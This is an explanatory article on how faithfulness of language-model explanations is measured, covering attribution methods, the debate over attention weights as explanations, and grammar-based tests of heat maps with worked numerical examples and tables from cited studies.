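# Checking whether explanations of language models are faithful

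## What a faithful explanation is and how attribution scores are computed

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every word that might come next or, after further training on a task such as sorting film reviews, a probability for every label. It does this with a neural network, which is a long series of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps. The numbers that govern these steps are called parameters, and an automatic procedure sets them during training. Large models have billions of parameters, and no one can simply read off from them why a particular input led to a particular output.

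Researchers who try to supply the missing reasons work in a field called interpretability or explainability. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an early example, a text classifier much simpler than a modern language model, trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It labelled 94% of unseen posts correctly, but the explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the deciding words, which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem, but the explanation is useful only if the classifier really relied on those words.

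Explanations take several forms. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) illustrates three of them with one fact-checking example, in which a model has to judge whether the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. A highlight is the set of words or passages that score highest for influence on the output, here perhaps "Rodney", "California" and "USA". The procedure that computes the scores is called an attribution method. A self-explanation is the model's written account of its own answer, for instance that the riots took place in Los Angeles County, the county with the most inhabitants. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

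A written explanation can contribute to a model's answer only if the model writes it before the answer. In Sun's notation, a model that explains afterwards draws an answer y from p(y | x), where x is the input, and then an explanation z from p(z | x, y). A model that uses a chain of thought r draws r from p(r | x) and then the answer from p(y | x, r), so the reasoning can affect the answer, but the formula does not show how much.

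### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing or reasonable the explanation looks to a person. The terms vary, and some authors call faithfulness "fidelity" and plausibility "persuasiveness". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that many researchers conflated the two or did not say which they had measured.

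An explanation can easily be faithful or plausible without being both. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of over 110 explanation methods, describes the two extremes. A printout of all the model's parameters would be perfectly faithful, but no reader would find it convincing or even intelligible. If people were asked which words they would go by, and their answer was presented as the model's reasons, the explanation would be as plausible as an explanation can get but would have no connection with the model.

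Jacovi and Goldberg give two examples of why the difference matters. In one, a judge sees a program's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's actual reasons. If the explanation points to earlier convictions but the program relied on the defendant's address, the judge has a seemingly good reason to trust a prediction that should not be trusted. For this use, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, worse than an explanation nobody believes.

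Their other example is fictional and deliberately extreme. A system shows its users a heat map, which is the input text with the supposedly important words coloured in. When the system's answer is right, it colours random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it colours random punctuation marks. Users soon find the maps with coloured words more convincing, so they accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones. By the measure of user performance, the heat maps are a success, even though they are random and reflect nothing about how the system reached its answers. They help users only because how good the explanation looks is correlated with how good the answer is. Any such correlation, however small, is enough to improve user performance, so Jacovi and Goldberg do not accept that improvement as evidence of faithfulness.

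It is also a mistake to reject an explanation because it looks silly, as the list containing "Posting" and "Host" did. Lyu and colleagues note that when an explanation of a film-review classifier picks out "the" and "a" instead of "awesome", either the explanation is wrong or the classifier really depends on "the" and "a".

### How the methods score words

Let f(x) be the number the model computes, such as its score for the label "favourable", and let x₁, x₂ and so on be the words of the input. An attribution method returns one number φᵢ for each word i. Most methods also need a baseline that represents the absence of the words, such as an empty text, a row of blanks, or a row of zeros. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Methods that use slopes compute a value for each number in this list and add the values to get φᵢ.

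Ablation is the most direct method. One removes or masks a word, runs the model again and takes the difference:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Removing one word at a time requires one extra run of the model for each word. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, point out that this method treats the words as independent of each other, and that the shortened text may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

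Gradient times input needs no removal. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to word i: how fast f changes when xᵢ changes by a tiny amount. The method multiplies this slope by the input itself:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an investment to explain the multiplication. An investor puts x₁ = $100,000 in one fund and x₂ = $1,000 in another, and the capital after ten years is 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would earn more in the second fund. Multiplying each slope by the amount invested gives that fund's contribution to the final $115,000, which is $105,000 for the first fund and $10,000 for the second.

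A slope taken at a single point can mislead, because networks contain steps that flatten out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives x no credit at all, although x is responsible for the whole rise. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over a straight path from the baseline b to the input:

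φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here α runs from 0, at the baseline, to 1, at the actual input. The words' scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral.

Shapley values divide the same difference by another rule, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a cooperative game. Let the words arrive one at a time in some order, and note by how much each arrival changes the output. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With d words, and v(S) for the output when only the words in the set S are present, this comes to

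φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain word i. There are 2 to the power d sets of words to evaluate, more than a million for a text of twenty words, so in practice everyone approximates. The best-known approximations come from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), in which Lundberg and Lee introduced the method called SHAP and proposed to regard any explanation of a prediction as a small model in its own right.

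LIME, the method with which Ribeiro and colleagues found the word "Posting", takes that idea literally. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the model on each, and then fits a simple formula g, a weighted sum of word presences, to the results. Copies that resemble the original text count for more. In symbols, LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

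over the copies z, where the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D between copy and original grows, and σ sets how quickly it shrinks. A cap on the number of words in g keeps the result readable. The coefficients of g are the scores.

Attention weights cost nothing extra, because the model computes them anyway. At many points in a typical language model, the network combines information from different words by taking a weighted average, and the attention weights are the weights in that average:

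aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where sᵢ is a number that the network computes for the match between word i and the position it is working on. Zhao and colleagues describe a whole family of tools that display these weights as heat maps. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so they cannot indicate that a word counted against an output, and researchers have disputed at length whether they indicate influence at all.

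### One input, several sets of scores

A model small enough to write down in full shows how far apart these methods can be. Let the model judge sentiment by

f = 2·good − 4·good·not

where each word stands for 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The text "good" scores 2, "not" alone scores 0, the empty text scores 0, and "not good" scores 2 − 4 = −2. As a rough model of negation this is quite sensible. How much did each word contribute to the −2?

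Ablation compares the output for "not good", which is −2, with the output after removing each word. Removing "good" changes the output to 0, so "good" gets −2 − 0 = −2. Removing "not" changes it to 2, so "not" gets −2 − 2 = −4. Gradient times input gives the same scores. Both inputs are 1, so each score equals the slope, which is 2 − 4·not = −2 for "good" and −4·good = −4 for "not".

Integrated gradients starts from the empty text and raises the values for both words together from 0 to 1. The slope for "good" falls steadily from 2 to −2, averaging 0, and the slope for "not" falls from 0 to −4, averaging −2. Shapley values give the same scores by averaging over the two orders in which the words can be added. If "good" is added first, it contributes 2, and "not" then contributes −4. If "not" is added first, it contributes 0, and "good" then contributes −2. The averages are 0 for "good" and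 −2 for "not".

| Method | good | not | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Gradient times input | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Integrated gradients from the empty text | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Shapley values from the empty text | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients from the text "good" | 0 | −4 | −4 |

LIME's scores can match the Shapley scores or come close to the ablation scores, depending on σ, which sets the weight of each text and isn't shown on a heat map. If the four possible texts have equal weight, the best simple formula is 1 + 0·good − 2·not, which gives the Shapley scores. If the full text has weight 1, the one-word texts ½ each and the empty text ¼, "good" gets about −0.67 and "not" about −2.67. As the weight of the empty text approaches zero, the scores approach the ablation scores of −2 and −4.

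None of these calculations contains an error, and there is nothing about the model left to find out. The scores differ because they answer different questions. Ablation gives the effect of taking "good" away while "not" stays, and that effect is real: "not good" is a worse verdict than a bare "not". Integrated gradients and Shapley values give a fair division of the difference between "not good" and silence, in which the good that "good" does on its own cancels the harm it does in company. A reader who expects +2 for "good", since it is after all a positive word, also has a question in mind, namely what the word does when it arrives first. (Integrated gradients and Shapley values need not agree with each other either. Sundararajan and colleagues take the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, Shapley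 values give half to each, and the inventors of integrated gradients concede that a preference for one result over the other is somewhat subjective.)

The last row of the table shows the effect of the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, show the same effect with the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 1). Integrated gradients split the credit evenly when the baseline is (0, 0) and give all of it to x₂ when the baseline is (1, 0). Sarpong and Commey describe this as disagreement without error.

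The problem comes from the product of the two words, and a cleverer formula wouldn't remove it. Removing "good" from "not good" accounts for −2, removing "not" accounts for −4, and removing both accounts for −2. If each word gets one score, the scores can't add up correctly in all three cases. Ancona and colleagues proved this more generally. For the methods they compared, including ablation, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the scores can add up to the effect of removing every set of inputs only if the model behaves linearly, meaning that each input contributes independently of the others. In that case, the methods all give identical scores. In their experiments on film reviews, a very shallow network behaved almost linearly, and the methods agreed.

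Attribution methods seldom agree on larger models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the inputs in the same order. They conclude that a disagreement between methods with different baselines or different notions of absence reflects those choices and not the model, and they want every study to report the choices. This is sound advice for researchers, but it helps the judge in the courtroom less, because the judge sees a coloured text without a note on its baseline and will read the colours as an answer to whatever question the judge has.

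### Three assumptions, five rules and a matter of degree

If faithfulness means agreement with what the model used, a test of faithfulness needs a criterion for agreement. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the tests then in use and identified three assumptions behind them, without endorsing any of the assumptions.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models whose decisions always coincide. Sundararajan and colleagues require attribution methods to explain such models identically, arguing that credit for an output should not depend on details of the implementation. Lyu and colleagues reject this requirement. They observe that many sorting algorithms produce the same results through quite different steps, and that it would be odd if they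 all had the same explanation. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of explanation. Two sorting programs respond to their input in the same way, so a highlight of the input might well be the same for both, but a step-by-step account of what each program did should differ.

Another kind of test rests on the same assumption. An explanation is unfaithful if it leads to a different decision from the model's. If the explanation can compute an output, as LIME's formula can, researchers can compare that output with the model's. For other explanations, experimenters have shown people the input and the explanation and asked them to predict the model's output. Lyu and colleagues think well of such tests but warn that people may predict wrongly because the explanation is unclear rather than false, or correctly because it gives away the answer.

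According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so explanations should not change much when the input barely changes. Lyu and colleagues object that, given two photographs of cats that differ only in fur length, a model may recognise one cat by its body and the other by its ears. An unstable explanation could then accurately describe an unstable model. With text, it is also hard to say what would count as a barely noticeable change to a word.

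The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Heat maps rely on it, as do tests that delete either the highlighted words or everything else and check how the output changes. The assumption fails for "not good", because "not" reverses the effect of "good". It also fails for a sentence that Lyu and colleagues quote, "This movie is mediocre, maybe even bad". The review stays negative if either "mediocre" or "bad" is removed, so removing one word at a time would suggest that neither matters.

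Alongside the assumptions, Jacovi and Goldberg give five rules for evaluating explanations. Researchers should state whether they are measuring faithfulness or plausibility, and they should not exempt a model from testing because its designers call it inherently interpretable. The third rule, against relying on user performance, follows from the random heat maps. The last two have most influenced how later authors judge a test. Faithfulness tests should not rely on people's ratings of an explanation's quality, because people do not know how the model works and would not need an explanation if they did. The tests also should not use human gold labels, the correct answers that annotators supply. A model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes do, and judging explanations by what the model should have done shifts the test towards measuring plausibility.

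If the three assumptions were applied strictly, no method would count as faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that paper after paper found a counterexample to some method and called the method unfaithful, and they expected this to go on indefinitely. Any explanation that a person can read is an approximation, so it will always disagree with the model on some inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues had similarly argued in 2016 that complete faithfulness is often impossible without a complete description of the model, and that one should aim for an explanation that holds near the input being explained. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some regions of the input but not others, and the useful result would be to establish where it can be relied on.

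The small sentiment model gives one possible example of such a degree. LIME's formula with equal weights, 1 − 2·not, predicts 1, 1, −1 and −1 for the empty text, "good", "not" and "not good". The true outputs are 0, 2, 0 and −2. The formula is off by 1 every time, and it gives "good" no effect, although the word changes the true output. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users this kind of error along with the explanation. But the error only measures how well the formula matches the model's outputs, and only on texts with words missing.

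Later work has kept the definitions and most of the rules. Lyu and colleagues adopt Jacovi and Goldberg's wording but call it a loose description. They report that the field still has no consistent formal definition, that in practice each study defines faithfulness by the test it runs, and that the tests give conflicting results. Sun (2026) still separates faithfulness from plausibility and adds a third quality, utility, which is whether an explanation helps people reach a goal. Sun's comparison of three styles of highlight supports the separation. Highlights made of linked pairs of phrases did best on most measures, but better scores on one standard measure of faithfulness went with lower agreement with the words human annotators had chosen.

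### Reference checks and the missing ground truth

Measuring how faithful an explanation is requires a ground truth, which is what the model in fact used. For the sentiment model, we can read this directly from the page. In a language model it is spread over billions of parameters, and Sun and Lyu and colleagues agree that existing tests are stand-ins for a comparison that nobody can make directly. Asking experts does not help, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg give. Experiments on the model do help, but their results are hard to interpret. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of could separate faults in the attribution method, faults in the model, and strange reactions of the model to inputs that the experimenter had altered. They turned instead to axioms, mathematical properties that a good method ought to have. Lyu and colleagues accept some axioms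 as tests, but only for showing that a method is flawed, since a method that satisfies them all may still be wrong about a given model.

The remaining method is the reference check, which compares an explanation with evidence about the model from another source. Sometimes that evidence is complete. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to classifiers simple enough for a person to read, such as decision trees, and Lyu and colleagues report that it recovered 90% of the important features. In other experiments, researchers build the training data so that only one feature can lead to the right label, which means a model that succeeds must have used it. More often the evidence is partial. The count of training posts that contain "Posting", which comes from the data rather than from LIME, is a modest reference check on LIME's list. It shows that the classifier had ample opportunity to learn the shortcut,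 but not that it did.

It is hard to make a reference check independent of the explanation methods it grades. Lyu and colleagues point out that grading highlights by deleting the highlighted words means treating another explanation method, ablation, as the truth, which favours methods that resemble it. Full knowledge of the model is not always enough either. For "not good", the whole function is known, but it doesn't determine whether "good" should score −2 or 0. It does establish that the model used both words and no third one, and that removing "not" would change the output from −2 to +2. A reference check can be decisive only on questions like these, where the model's behaviour allows one answer and an explanation can be plainly wrong.

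## Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights look more like an explanation than any other score described so far. The network uses them to compute its answer, and because they add up to 1, they are easy to read as shares of importance. When a heat map of a hostile film review puts most of the weight on "waste", the classifier seems to read much as a person would. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, observed that researchers often presented such maps as insight into how a model works (Wallace had done so too). As far as they knew, nobody had formally tested whether the heavily weighted words were responsible for the output. The dispute that followed was a major reason researchers tried to measure faithfulness.

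Most of their classifiers were bidirectional LSTMs, an older kind of network than those behind today's language models. An LSTM goes through a text one word at a time and carries a running summary along, and a bidirectional one does this from both ends. At each position t it produces a list of numbers hₜ, called the hidden state. The attention layer gives each hidden state a weight αₜ, and the last layer computes the prediction from the weighted sum:

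ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

Here θ stands for the last layer's parameters, and σ turns the result into a probability. A heat map shows αₜ over the word at position t, but αₜ is the weight on hₜ, which also contains information about the surrounding words. Much of the dispute comes from this difference.

### Two tests of attention

Jain and Wallace trained classifiers on film reviews, tweets about drug reactions, newsgroup posts, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They also trained models to answer questions about a text and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different attention weights should lead to different predictions.

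"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the effect of removing the word. It ranked the words of every text by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. With the bidirectional LSTM, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from −0.02 on one question-answering task to 0.49 on some of the tweets, and was about 0.44 on long film reviews. The τ between gradients and word removal was on average 0.2 to 0.25 higher than the τ between attention and either of them.

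When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, τ between attention and gradients rose to 0.50–0.79. Part of this rise follows from the formula above, because they held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients. If hₜ depends only on word t, the gradient for that word is proportional to αₜ, so words with large weights tend to have large gradients. In an LSTM, each word affects many hidden states, and its gradient is a sum over all of them.

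Their other test changed only the weights. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction, which was often small even when one word had held most of the weight. Then they searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured this difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and at most 0.69, and for many texts they found weights close to the maximum. In a review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the largest weight moved from "waste" to "was", but the model still gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Changing the weights did change the prediction for texts that the model labelled as diabetes cases, probably because a few words such as "diabetic" are enough to determine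 the label.

For example, suppose θ · hₜ is −4 at "waste", −4 at "was" and 0 at "movie", because the LSTM has carried the negative sentiment from "waste" forward to "was". Attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 then give a sum of −3.6, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The second heat map highlights "was" instead of "waste", but "was" is not a reason for the prediction, because the information came from "waste" in both cases.

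In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently ran an easier test. They checked whether attention picks out the hidden states that matter to the last layer, not whether it picks out the important words. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. They set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran the last layer. This usually had more effect than removing a randomly chosen weight, which is some evidence in favour of attention as an explanation. But in the models that applied attention to whole sentences, the decision stayed the same after either removal for 84 to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, even though the texts typically had ten sentences or fewer.

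Serrano and Smith then removed attention weights one by one, from the largest down, until the model's decision changed. For comparison, they also removed them in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In each of the 16 models whose encoders mix information between positions, the gradient order changed the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In some models, the decision changed only after nearly all the weights were gone. Models without such an encoder needed far fewer removals, and the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

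This is stronger evidence than a low τ because Serrano and Smith treated gradients as another order to try, not as the truth about importance. They compared the orders by how few attention weights had to be removed before the model's decision changed. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, agreed that people could misuse attention weights but denied that the substitute weights proved much. In a trained network, a component that was trained together with all the others computes the weights from the text. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any one model would produce such weights across a dataset. They also had a lot of freedom in the search, because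 an average long film review has 179 words, each with its own weight, and the prediction is a single number. If no trained model would produce a set of weights, those weights are hardly a rival explanation of what a trained model did.

Even a genuine alternative explanation would not make the original attention-based one false, and Wiegreffe and Pinter saw no reason why a prediction should have only one explanation. In the first version of their paper, Jain and Wallace had said that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible. They dropped this claim in a later version, conceding that several plausible explanations may exist and that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the substitute weights. But they maintained that if there are several plausible explanations, the model should highlight all of them.

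Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests of their own. They first checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all by training versions that gave every position the same weight. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, barely fell for the classifier of hockey and baseball posts, from 0.942 to 0.934. It fell more for the diabetes classifier, from 0.775 to 0.706. If a classifier does as well without learned weights, finding that shuffling them changes little is no evidence against attention in general, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets. They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The attention weights were similar each time on short film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive.

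Next they built the rival that was missing from the earlier work. They trained a whole new model to minimise

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where TVD is the distance between its predictions and the original model's, KL measures how far apart the two models' attention weights are, and λ sets the balance. On all four remaining datasets they obtained models that were about as accurate as the originals, with attention weights at an average divergence of 0.41 to 0.51. Such rivals therefore exist. They were less extreme than the weights Jain and Wallace had found text by text, but Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that they should worry anyone who hopes to read the one true explanation off attention weights.

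Their remaining test took the attention weights from the LSTM and gave them to a much simpler network, which processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help this network. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
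| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the rival LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network predicted better with the original LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned for itself, and it did far worse with the rival LSTM's weights, except on anaemia. So ordinary attention weights pick out words that help to predict the label. This does not establish whether the original LSTM relied on those words, because the simple network's success is evidence about the task as much as about the LSTM. The rival LSTM also predicted about as well as the original, although its attention weights were mostly poor guides, so good predictions do not guarantee an informative heat map.

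Rival models that make the same predictions with different attention weights don't show that attention is unfaithful either. A rival has different parameters and may reach its predictions in a different way, so both models' heat maps could be faithful. Treating the heat maps as contradictory assumes that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, which is the first of the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified the following year.

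### Agreement is not ground truth

The correlation test is the weakest step in the case against attention, although Wiegreffe and Pinter found it convincing and did not challenge it. A low τ between attention and gradients means either that at least one of them fails to rank words by influence or that they measure different kinds of influence, but it doesn't show which. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients and ablation should not count as ground truth, and that how strong the correlation ought to be was subjective. Other researchers then presented a higher correlation with some established method as evidence that their version of attention was more faithful.

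Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, checked whether the established methods themselves pass this test. They compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (a relative of integrated gradients) and two approximations of Shapley values on five datasets. They used two models, a bidirectional LSTM, like Jain and Wallace's, and DistilBERT, a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models).

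Attention agreed poorly with every other method, with an average τ between 0.01 and 0.32. But on DistilBERT, the other methods also agreed poorly with one another. Between LIME and DeepLIFT, τ ranged from 0.003 to 0.15. The two approximations of Shapley values, which are supposed to estimate the same quantity, reached only 0.04 to 0.18. The exceptions were pairs in which one method builds on the other, such as DeepLIFT and the approximation derived from it, with values from 0.45 to 0.60. On the LSTM, several methods agreed strongly when the model classified a single text (0.87 between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on short reviews) but much less when it compared two texts. LIME and DeepLIFT would therefore also fail the test that attention had failed if each were judged by its agreement with the other.

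A low τ can also exaggerate the disagreement between methods. In one short review, nearly all the methods gave "technically" a high score and their heat maps looked alike, yet the average τ was 0.01. Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, so the order of a dozen unimportant words can outweigh agreement on the one that matters. Neely and colleagues also doubted that a single ideal ranking exists, and the small model of "not good" supports their doubt, since correct calculations gave it several different sets of scores. Their practical advice is less convincing, because they suggest trying various methods and having people check which explanations match their intuition, which would select for plausibility.

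Without the correlation test, the evidence against using attention weights as explanations comes from experiments in which researchers changed the weights. That evidence is more modest but sound. Attention weights rank hidden states by importance fairly well when each hidden state represents one word, but much less reliably once the encoder has mixed the words together.

### Attention in large language models

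Results from the classifiers of 2019 don't transfer directly to current language models. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the dispute mainly concerned models that classify text rather than write it. Those classifiers also had only one or two layers of attention. Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model by current standards, has 28 layers with 24 attention heads each, and every head computes its own weights. That makes 672 weights between a new word and each earlier one, so anyone who wants a single heat map must select or combine them.

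Attention weights can also be nearly identical when the outcomes differ. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied models told not to use a particular word. Where the pull towards the forbidden word was strong, average attention to its mention in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it complied. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. Averaging over heads could hide a difference in a few of them, but a heat map of these averages would not help a reader tell whether the model had complied.

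Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, took the differences between heads as their starting point. When a model answered a question about field goals in an American football report, one head gave high weights to the distances that appeared in the answer, while two others favoured seemingly unrelated parts of the text. Their method, AT2, therefore gives each head its own coefficient:

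φᵢ = Σ θₗₕ aₗₕ(i)

where aₗₕ(i) is the attention that head h in layer l pays to passage i, averaged over the words of the answer. To find the coefficients θₗₕ, they remove random parts of many example texts, measure how the probability of the model's answer changes, and fit the formula to the results. After that, a new answer needs no ablation. AT2 performed about as well as methods that carry out many ablations for every answer, at a fraction of the cost, even where a plain average over heads was quite inaccurate. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same idea for regions of an image. Attention is useful here as raw material for predicting ablation, and the predictions can be no more faithful than ablation itself.

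Raw attention still has some value as an explanation, and gradients, which were once the standard for judging it, have sometimes done worse. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested both on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of words with the highest scores, deleted the rest, and checked how often this preserved the model's prediction better than keeping the same number of random words. Attention beat gradients on short film reviews. Across four tasks, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than random words, and only four of those 18 involved attention. But the result for attention could depend on how words were removed. For one Llama model judging pairs of sentences, attention beat random words 86.4% of the time when the other words were deleted, but 42.6% of the time when they were replaced with words from other texts.

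Attention can also be combined with gradients. Serrano and Smith found in 2019 that ranking by the product of attention and gradients often changed a decision with the fewest removals. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested one such combination, Grad-ELLM, on a Llama and a Mistral model. It had the best average of nine methods on comprehensiveness, which is how far the output shifts when the high-scoring words are removed. On one model it scored 0.919, against 0.768 for raw attention from the last layer and 0.779 for random scores. On the other model the three scores were close, at 0.520, 0.507 and 0.499. On sufficiency, which is how well the high-scoring words preserve the output by themselves, raw attention was slightly ahead of Grad-ELLM on both models. Grad-ELLM's large lead on the first model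 also came entirely from one of the five datasets, a set of yes-or-no questions with scores as high as 2.4. On the other four, raw attention averaged 0.567 and Grad-ELLM 0.550.

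## Related words that the model did not use

An explanation can highlight a word that is related to the topic, or next to the word that matters, but that had little effect on the prediction. These mistakes are hard to catch because the highlighted words look sensible. Researchers have studied them mostly with grammar, where it is fairly clear which word should matter.

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural. "Keys" is the cue, the word that should determine the prediction, and "cabinet" is the distractor, a related word nearby that should not. Distractors mislead people too. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) describes a 1991 experiment by Bock and Miller in which speakers completing "the key to the cabinets" often continued with "are". According to *Under the Hood* (2018), a language model must detect the subject's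 number, store it while processing the words that follow, and identify which verb it belongs to.

If a model writes "are" and the heat map colours "keys", then "keys" is the word the model should have used according to grammar, but the model may have used a different one.

### Heat maps tested on grammar

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, tested attribution methods on four English datasets. Two concern whether a verb should be singular or plural. The first has 1,448 cases from newspaper text, each with at least one noun that differs in number from the verb. The second has 6,280 sentence beginnings made from templates, such as "the consultant that loves the parents", which calls for a singular verb. The other two datasets concern the gender of a pronoun. One has 586 document excerpts, many several hundred words long. The other has 1,000 template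 sentences such as "The bride examined the son for injuries because", which could continue with either "she" or "he".

The models were an LSTM, a related network called a QRNN, and a transformer with 16 layers and 247 million parameters. Ding and Koehn compared gradient times input with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which here averaged the gradient over 30 copies of the input with random noise added.

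Ding and Koehn first had to change the models slightly. After "At the polling station people", a model might predict "vote". The phrase "polling station" is a good reason to predict "vote" rather than "sing", but it has no bearing on whether the verb is singular or plural. Ding and Koehn therefore replaced each model's last layer with one that predicts only grammatical number or gender, and left the other layers unchanged. The heat maps then concern only agreement, although they explain a slightly different model.

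In the main test, which Ding and Koehn call a plausibility test, nouns that match the correct verb in number are cues and the others are distractors. If the model predicts the correct number, the heat map passes when the highest-scoring cue beats the highest-scoring distractor. If the model predicts the wrong number, the heat map passes only when a distractor scores highest. The second rule applied often in the template sentences, where the transformer got the number right only 59% of the time, compared with 92% in the newspaper cases. The table gives the share of heat maps that passed. Random scores would pass about half the time.

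| Model and method | Number, newspaper | Number, templates | Gender, documents | Gender, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient times input | 0.452 | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.403 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.780 | 0.950 | 0.799 | 0.984 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.816 | 0.888 | 0.585 | 0.881 |
| QRNN, gradient times input | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.669 | 0.242 |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 0.575 | 0.707 | 0.503 | 0.790 |
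| QRNN, integrated gradients | 0.697 | 0.797 | 0.737 | 0.768 |
| Transformer, gradient times input | 0.551 | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.781 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.842 | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.994 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.806 |

Gradient times input had a pass rate below 50% in six of its twelve results. SmoothGrad did very well on the transformer and poorly on the QRNN. On newspaper text, the better methods also did worse when the model was wrong, which matters because people most want explanations of mistakes. SmoothGrad's pass rate on the transformer was 85% for correct predictions and 74% for mistakes, and the rate for integrated gradients on the LSTM fell from 86% to 57%. The transformer made only about 117 mistakes on this dataset, so the 74% is a rough estimate.

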